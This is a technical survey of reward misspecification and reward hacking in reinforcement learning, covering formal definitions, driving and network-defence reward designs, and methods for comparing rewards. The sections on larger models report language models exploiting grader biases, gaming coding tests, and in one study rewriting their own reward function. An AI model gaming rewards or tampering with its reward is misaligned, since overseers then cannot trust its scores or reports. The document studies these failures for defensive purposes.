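In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote faulty rewards on purpose to study two questions that single anecdotes cannot answer: how often a faulty reward does harm, and which agents are most likely to exploit it. In four simulations, they defined a true reward, trained agents on altered versions of it, and scored the resulting policies with both the true and the altered rewards.

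| Simulation | Change made in the proxy reward | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weights |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of average journey time | Wrong concept |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Wrong scope |
| Pandemic policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Wrong weights |
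| Pandemic policy | No penalty for political cost | Wrong concept |
| The video game Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weights |
| The video game Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | Wrong concept |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Wrong concept |

A reward with the wrong weights includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with the wrong concept measures something other than what the designer has in mind, such as average speed instead of journey time. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

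The researchers then varied how capable the agents were. They changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In separate tests, they trained agents for longer, let them control a vehicle more finely, or gave them better information, for example by testing more of the simulated population for infection. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain level of capability.

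One of the sudden drops came from rewarding the agent for average speed in a traffic simulation. Cars controlled by a model of human drivers travel along a highway, while the agent controls cars that join from a ramp. Agents with smaller networks merged, but agents above a certain network size kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Merging slows the traffic on the highway, where there are many more cars than on the ramp. Suppose that nineteen cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all twenty then drive at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays on the ramp and the other nineteen drive at 20, the average is 19. The proxy reward is higher when the car stays, although that car never arrives and the average journey time grows for as long as the simulation runs.

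In the pandemic simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both infections and the total burden of restrictions low. But the rules were strict while hospitals were nearly empty, and the proxy reward left out the political damage this causes.

The researchers deliberately put these faults in the main objective. The penalty for shooting comes closest to an added shaping term, and it did not lower the true reward. The results still apply to shaping, because a dense reward is usually a weighted sum of several measures and can contain all three kinds of error. Because the researchers picked the proxies themselves, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers get such sums wrong. The four harmless proxies show that an inaccurate reward can be good enough, even for a capable agent.

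A sudden drop is hard to anticipate by testing weaker agents, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task. A detector receives a policy known to behave acceptably and an unknown policy, and has to judge whether the unknown one is harmful. Their first detectors compared how likely the two policies were to choose each action. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it gives a harmful policy a higher alarm value than an acceptable one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one set of policies.

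In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a possible reason for the poor results. They retested the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations while penalising agents for moving away from an ordinary reference policy. The penalty prevented reward hacking more effectively when it was based on differences in how often the agent ended up in each situation than when it was based on differences in its choice of actions. On the ramp, a driver may differ from the others only by braking at one critical moment, yet that determines where all the cars end up.

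### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

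Moving from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never gives a higher reward to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner.

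That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment, if all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for an agent that may toss a coin at the start of an episode to decide between the best and the worst policy. By changing the odds, the agent can produce any return between the two extremes. For any other policy, some odds match its true return and some odds match its proxy return. If these differ, odds halfway between them give a policy that is better than that policy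 by one reward and worse by the other. In an unhackable pair they must therefore always be the same, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. The full proof covers policies that choose each action from the current state alone.

Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. A proxy that omits or simplifies a consideration generally does not meet it.

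The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that training will go wrong. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely an agent is to learn either policy. The same result holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a small exception that the original proof overlooked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such a proxy need not exist if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, all lie on one straight line. Returns then rise or fall steadily along that line, so a second reward can only keep the order, reverse it or make all the policies equal.

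Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers care about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that a chosen reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The definition leaves out disagreements between the proxy and the true reward over policies that nobody would use, but what counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of reference policy.

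### Why more training can first help and then harm

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in small simulated tasks with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. As they gradually increased the pressure to optimise the proxy, the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs with rewards that people write by hand.

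Geometry can explain why training on a proxy reward may first raise the true return and then lower it. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction in which its return increases fastest. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is below 90 degrees, the first part of this path also increases the true return. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can continue only along that face, and this new direction may reduce the true return.

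In one example, a robot divides its time between the kitchen, the hall and doing nothing. An hour in the kitchen has a true reward of 2 and an hour in the hall has a true reward of 1, but the designer has swapped the two values in the proxy reward. Before training, the robot spends a third of its time on each.

| Stage of training | Kitchen | Hall | Idle | Proxy return per hour | True return per hour |
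|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No idle time left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Fully trained | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first the robot works in the hall during time it used to spend idle, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once it has no idle time left, spending more time in the hall means spending less in the kitchen. The proxy return keeps rising, but the true return falls back to where it started.

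Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a rule for when to stop training. The designer first estimates the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. The designer then stops training when the gain in proxy return, divided by the distance the policy has moved, falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. Training past that point would reduce the return under at least one possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy.

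For the robot, the angle is 60 degrees, which gives a threshold of about 1.22. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 while the robot is giving up idle time and 0.71 after that, so the rule stops training when the gain drops, which is the best point on this path. But a designer who allows for a 60-degree angle when the proxy is exactly right will also stop there, and end up with 1.67 instead of 2.

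Early stopping prevented the drop in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the environment. The rule also needs a trustworthy upper limit on the angle, because the protection may fail completely if the true angle is larger. The visit counts are also difficult to compute in large tasks. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than achieving the best result.

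### Larger models

The agents in these experiments are small compared with the language models now trained by reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the newer work and concludes that the problem has persisted and grows worse as models become more capable and training more intensive. The paper argues that any score compresses a complicated human aim into a few numbers, and that a stronger model is better at finding behaviour that earns the same score as success without achieving the aim.

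Some newer experiments closely resemble the older findings. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a four-billion-parameter language model learned to exploit a grader's biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. After a point in training that varied substantially between experiments, the proxy reward kept rising while an unbiased score fell or stalled. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size. Visible hacking of coding tasks appeared only in models that had also learned to reason about what the automatic grader would accept.

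Other results point the opposite way. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding models' scores on visible tests and on hidden tests of the same program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had no gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found less hacking in larger models and under a better reward. The hacking rate was still 11.9 per cent with both a larger model and a better reward.

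These findings are compatible if capability has two effects. A stronger model is better at finding loopholes, but it is also better at the intended task, so it needs them less. In *SpecBench*, nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the weaker ones failed the hidden tests because they had not built a properly working program. On the highway ramp, even the small networks could merge, so extra capability could improve little except the proxy score.

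The evidence on language models is also thinner than the number of papers suggests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the signal for reward hacking as weak but consistent, based on two studies. In one, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function without being taught to. They did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and the training was set up to encourage such behaviour.

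Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a simplified text version of the boat race, set on a small circular track where some squares carry arrows. The agent earns a reward for entering an arrow square in the right direction, and a hidden score measures real progress around the track. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more reward, 24.1 on average against 9.4, so GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even for earning reward.

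Training smaller models, with seven and fourteen billion parameters, on the task produced a clearer case. They settled on the same loop and earned a reward of about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The largest model's training stopped before it had fully converged. The loop earns almost exactly as much reward as racing does. In the original version of the track, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, each arrow adds 3 points and each step subtracts 1. Going back and forth earns 1 point every two steps, and a lap of eight steps with four arrows earns 4, so both average half a point per step.

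The arrows are the whole reward, so the fault is again in the main objective. A small bonus for each completed lap would make racing the better policy. But the bonus might not have changed what these models learned. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never tried a full lap during training, so they would never have received it.

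## Rewards for automated driving, and ways to check a reward before training

In the text version of the boat race, a short calculation shows that stepping back and forth over an arrow gives as much reward as racing. A designer can do such a calculation before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did it for published rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Most of the rewards they could test gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash than to staying parked.

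Their review covers every relevant paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from specialist venues, 19 in total. They studied ten more closely and wrote to the authors for missing details.

### Eight checks on a driving reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

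| Check | Question for the designer | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward favour a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no argument that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping and 2 more arguably did; of the 8 studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Where people agree that one drive is better than another, do the returns agree? | 7 of 9 failed |
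| Risk tolerance | How likely may a crash become before staying parked scores higher? | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Does unwanted behaviour of the trained agent earn extra reward? | 1 mild case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
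| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the step length? | 9 of 10 |

The check for unsafe shaping is based on a textbook rule that a reward should measure outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them. The driving rewards often broke this rule. They penalised cars for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel, and rewarded them for overtaking. The habits these rewards encourage are reasonable, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the two separately and reporting the return for each, so that readers can tell whether bad driving comes from the reward or from incomplete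 training.

The researchers checked the preference order by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. One reward that failed this check came with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and a little more for gaining speed, and subtracts points for damage and for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes gets about 501 points and the parked car gets none. By the researchers' account of the formula, wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount the reward gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

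CARLA's reward for distance has the form of a change in potential. But the crash ends the episode while the potential is still high, so the car keeps its 500 points. This breaks the rule that final states must have zero potential.

The two rewards that passed this check were also the only two of the ten without shaping. However, most of the failures came from rewarding the car for speed or distance at every step and giving a small fixed penalty for a crash, not from shaping terms such as penalties for lane position.

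### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still allow far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Their clearest example is a 2018 reward by David Isele and colleagues for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. An attempt ends after 20 seconds, and Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4. A parked car therefore earns 100 × (−0.01) = −1, and a successful one earns −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. A car that crashes halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. This gives

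p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Staying parked scores higher than driving only if the car crashes on more than 16.5 per cent of its attempts to cross. At that rate, it completes about five crossings for every crash, which at roughly 20 metres per crossing is one crash every 110 metres.

This calculation leaves out the discount factor of 0.99 that the designers used in training, but including it lowers the acceptable crash rate only to about 13 per cent. The time limit has a larger effect. When something blocked the car's view of the intersection, each attempt could last 60 seconds, so a car that stayed parked lost 3 points. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the car can crash on 35 per cent of its attempts and score as well as it would by staying parked. The acceptable crash rate is therefore highest when the view is blocked, which is also when a careful driver would wait longest.

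The strictest of the nine rewards, for driving through crowds, allows one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to bring the crash rate it allows down to that of those drivers. The comparison makes little sense for one of the nine rewards, which was designed for a racing video game.

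Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash brings a large penalty, it may learn to stay parked instead of learning to drive. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. None of the papers they examined in detail described its low penalty as a temporary training aid of this kind.

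### Faults that are harder to count

The one loophole in the review came from the racing game. The reward was higher when the car stayed in the middle of the track, so the car did so even where another line would have been faster. Knox and colleagues suspect they found no worse loopholes because the designers had noticed them during testing and adjusted the reward. They suggest checking for a loophole by taking a recorded drive, changing only the unwanted behaviour, and calculating the return for both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

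Passenger comfort is an example of a missing attribute. A reward based only on progress does not directly penalize harsh braking. A reward can be redundant if it includes both a collision penalty and the cost of repairs, since both count damage to the car.

Even a reward for progress can be hard to get right. If it equals the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway earns as much reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most passengers would prefer the second service. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would replace arbitrary weights with estimates, some of which already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020.

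*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also points out that driving is too complex for people to realistically search for every unwanted behaviour a reward might encourage, and proposes using software that generates critical traffic scenarios as a first step towards automating the search.

### Why a tuned reward may fit only one learner

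All eight research groups that described their design process had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it until the agent drove acceptably. The final reward can depend on the learning algorithm used during the adjustments. For example, take the corridor of length 10, with a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right and no penalty for stepping left. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal returns 1.04 and pacing back and forth returns 0.53, so a designer who tests the reward with this discount factor sees nothing wrong. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 200 steps, walking returns 1.87 and pacing returns 4.35, so a colleague who reuses the reward with these settings gets an agent that paces.

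Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it must go to the water to drink. The true score is the number of steps without hunger in a 200-step episode.

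A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. They trained ten agents per reward and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

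They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.12 between rankings from different discount factors, and 0.11 between rankings from two learning rates, which set how far each experience changes the table. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that worked well in one set-up was hardly more likely than any other to work well in another.

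In the most extreme case, agents trained with a variant of DQN averaged 46 steps per episode without hunger, while those trained with another algorithm, A2C, averaged almost none on the same reward. Because Booth and colleagues had picked this case for its large gap, they repeated it with 30 new agents per algorithm, and the gap shrank to about 28 steps against 3. Noise probably explains part of the low correlations, since ten agents are too few to separate rewards of similar quality, but the retests show that at least the largest differences were real.

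### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to produce the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse true score, so shaping was unnecessary, but 29 of the 30 added it.

For sixteen of the final rewards, or 53 per cent, the policy that earned the most reward did worse at the task than the best possible policy in at least one placement of the food and water. The researchers calculated these policies directly, so poor training cannot explain the failures. One participant gave −0.05 points for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these and 1 for being neither. By a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water and never eats earns about 0.45 points per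 step. Going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.62 if they are three steps apart, but only 0.39 if they are nine apart. The reward therefore works when the food is close to the water, but favours never eating when it is far away.

Most participants (83 per cent) chose the reward values by judging how good each situation was on its own. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises their sum.

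Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest placements, 15 had overfitted. Booth and colleagues use this term when one of a person's earlier rewards did clearly better than the submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was low, since an advantage of four steps per episode under a single algorithm was enough, but some differences were much larger. With the DQN variant, one participant's discarded reward led to 28 steps per episode without hunger, and the submitted one to 0.2.

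Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the algorithm used to tune the reward has an advantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, a fixed one that specifies the task and another that aids training and may change with the algorithm.

### Comparing two rewards without training

If a designer has written two versions of a reward, a formula can measure how much they differ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training an agent on each version is slower and can miss a fault. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so the test finds nothing wrong. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three for the user.

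Subtracting one reward from the other does not work either, because potential-based shaping and a change of scale alter the numbers without altering the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' method, called EPIC, removes these differences before measuring. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers the reward for every move out of s by Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the part of the shaping that depends on s′, and the last term removes any constant.

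EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent with the best policy for the second reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

of the return it could have had under the first. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the first reward. K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the coverage distribution.

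EPIC does not use the rules of the environment, so its result also applies if those rules change. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the opposite approach and include them. Their standard form can, for example, be

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now a state that action a can actually lead to, and V is the value function of any fixed policy under R. The next step divides this form by its overall size, and the last measures the distance between the two results. A STARC distance of 0 means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

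The task with states A and B and a goal worth 4 shows the difference. For EPIC, the calculation below treats all nine moves between the three states as equally likely, including impossible ones. For STARC, it uses Euclidean length, which gives distances from 0 to 2.

| Change to the original reward | Best policy afterwards | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Finish | 0 | 0 |
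| Bonus of 0.5 for A to B | Finish | 0.06 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 for A to B | Loop for ever | 0.12 | 2 |

The agent's only real choice is at B, where it can finish or turn back. The STARC distance depends on this choice, so it jumps from its minimum to its maximum when the bonus becomes large enough to change it. The EPIC distance grows smoothly, even at the point where the choice changes. EPIC's guarantee is also weak here, because for the bonus of 1 the formula allows a loss of more than 200 points in a task where an agent can lose at most 3.6.

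Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible loss. The upper limit covers all pairs of policies, including those of agents that have not finished training, whereas EPIC's upper limit covers only the best policies. No method that ignores the environment can give a lower limit, because in some environments, such as one where actions have no effect, even opposite rewards cause no loss.

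However, these guarantees concern average returns. STARC does not distinguish a certain loss of 1 from a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 if both follow from the same action. The distance between two rewards can therefore be 0 even when their worst episodes differ, which is a problem for a designer who cares about those episodes.

### What the formulas require

Both methods need a second reward for comparison. If a designer has added shaping to a task with a clear original reward, such as one for winning a game, that original reward can be used. The designers of the driving rewards usually had not written down a true reward, so they would have had nothing to compare theirs with.

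EPIC also depends on the choice of moves. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward they called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it gives more for reaching one remote, wrong spot. When they took the moves from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than for any of the four rewards that other algorithms had learned from data. With moves from an expert's runs, it was almost zero. But agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards. Only a mixture of random and expert moves revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397. A designer who does not know where a loophole is may not include the moves that lead to it.

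*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible moves, where a reward learned from data can give meaningless numbers. This problem matters less for a hand-written formula. STARC avoids it but requires knowing, or being able to simulate, what each action leads to.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

People who cannot write down a correct reward can often say which of two attempts at a task is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient is Kendall's correlation between the two rankings:

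σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y is the number tied only in the human ranking.

Their example, which resembles the indifference calculation, compares four options. A safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of the crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The gamble therefore has a higher return than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Return and human preference agree on the other five pairs, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient would be the same if the only disagreement were about trivial details, so a designer still has to look at which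 pairs disagree.

Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. For every choice, they had a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. When the only other information was the two reward formulas, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95 per cent with an added chart of the rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding when they had the coefficient.

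These were favourable conditions. The ranking came from the true score, so it contained no human errors and took nobody any time. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward led to fewer than two steps per episode without hunger and the better one to at least 29, so few of the comparisons were close. Real users would have to rank the trajectories themselves, and the set would have to include the kinds of behaviour that a faulty reward encourages. Coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 on average with those from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93, but all the trajectories came from partly trained agents on one small grid. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the work from tuning rewards to learning them.

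### Use in computer security

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to driving, Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on grid worlds and simulated movement, and Muslimani and colleagues used a grid world. It is unclear whether anyone has applied these methods to a security task. A simulated network could supply the moves for EPIC or STARC, and the simulator's count of compromised machines, its ground truth score, could serve as the reference reward. That count would leave out the harm of interrupting users. For an indifference calculation, the designer would also have to decide how much interruption is acceptable to prevent one compromise.

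## The hand-designed rewards of two network-defence simulators

Cyber gyms are simulators in which a program is trained to defend a network against a scripted attacker. Their rewards usually penalise both compromised machines and interruptions to users. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, count at least 32 of these simulators. They warn that dense rewards make very different events numerically equal, and that these equivalences become harder to manage as networks grow. The equivalences are easy to see in the published rewards of two popular simulators, Yawning Titan and CAGE Challenge 2.

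### Yawning Titan

The UK government developed Yawning Titan and released it in July 2022, and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) oversees further work. According to the project's code repository, Dstl's *YAWNING TITAN* (2022), users can train only the defender. The attacker chooses its actions using preset probabilities.

The simulator represents a network as points and lines. Each point is a machine with a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, and each line joins two machines that can reach each other. In *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022) left out operating systems, users and passwords so that researchers could set up new networks quickly. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) object in *Automated Cyber Defence*, a review of the field, that neither side's actions match what one would expect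 in real cyber defence.

The attacker spreads from machines it already holds to their neighbours. An ordinary attack succeeds with probability

s²/(s + 1 − v)

where s is the attacker's skill and v the machine's vulnerability. An attacker with a skill of 0.25 succeeds on one attempt in four against the most vulnerable machines and on one in twenty against the least vulnerable. The defender moves after the attacker. It can scan for intrusions, make a machine less vulnerable, remove the attacker from it, restore it to its initial state, isolate it, reconnect it, or add a deceptive machine that slows the attacker down. Depending on the settings, the defender sees every compromised machine or only those it has detected.

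Andrew and colleagues penalised defensive actions to prevent trivial solutions, such as disconnecting every machine. The table shows the main entries of the published reward, as Bates and colleagues summarised them in 2026.

| Action or state in Yawning Titan | Points |
|---|---|
| Scan the network | 0 |
| Reduce a machine's vulnerability | −0.5, plus 4 × the reduction |
| Remove the attacker from a machine ("make node safe") | −0.5 |
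| Restore a machine | −1 |
| Isolate a machine | −10 |
| Reconnect a machine | 0 |
| Add a deceptive machine | −8 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| More than 30 per cent of machines compromised | −1 per compromised machine |

The penalty for isolating one machine is the same as for restoring ten. Compromised machines incur no penalty until they exceed 30 per cent of the network. In a network of ten machines with three compromised, a defender that does nothing therefore earns 0.5 points per step, on these numbers alone. With a fourth compromised, it loses 3.5 points per step. This gives the defender a reason to tolerate three intrusions and to fight the fourth. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. In the simplified version they wrote for their own experiments, a defender that does nothing loses 0.1 points instead of earning 0.5.

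*Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) describes further conditions in the full reward. The defender can lose points for restoring a machine that was already safe, and for doing nothing while many machines are compromised. In the paper's experiments, it also gained 100 points for lasting 500 steps and lost 100 if the attacker took over 80 per cent of the network, which ended the game. Because losing ends the game, this reward could favour giving up. Suppose the attacker holds nine of 18 machines and the penalty of 1 per compromised machine applies. The defender then loses 9 points per step, so if more than 22 steps remain, it would do better to lose at once than to hold that position to the end and gain the 100 points.

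Users can change all of this. Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* offers four built-in reward formulas, lets users write their own, and sets the points for winning and losing to zero by default. Andrew and colleagues used another formula in their own experiment. They added up the costs of all compromised machines and raised the sum to the power 1.5, so if each machine costs 1, four of them cost 8. The exponent implies that damage grows faster than the number of machines, but they included it because it had helped a reinforcement learning agent learn in a similar task.

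### CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE Challenge 2 began as a public competition to train the best defender in a simulator called CybORG, with a deadline in July 2022. The simulated network belongs to a fictional manufacturing business and has 13 machines in three parts, separated by firewalls. The user part contains five machines. The enterprise part contains three servers and the defender's own machine. The operational part contains three ordinary machines and the operational server, which runs a service essential to the factory. An attacker has to pass through the enterprise part to get from the user machines to the operational server.

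The attacker starts every episode in control of one user machine, and the defender cannot completely remove it from that machine. The attacker tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it for as long as possible. The competition used two attackers that follow scripts with some randomness. B-line has the network's layout and heads almost directly for the server, while Meander starts without the layout and explores each part of the network thoroughly before moving on.

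The defender chooses among 145 combinations of an action and a target. It can monitor or analyse a machine, remove an attacker that has not yet gained administrator access, restore the machine, or set up a decoy, a fake service that blocks and reveals any attempt to exploit it. Even a suitable action sometimes fails. The defender observes 52 bits, four for each machine. Two show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the machine, and two show the attacker's level of access. These signals are not fully reliable.

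| Event in CAGE Challenge 2 | Points |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to a user machine | −0.1 per step |
| Attacker has administrator access to an ordinary operational machine | −0.1 per step |
| Attacker has administrator access to an enterprise server | −1 per step |
| Attacker has administrator access to the operational server | −1 per step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |
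| Defender restores any machine | −1 |

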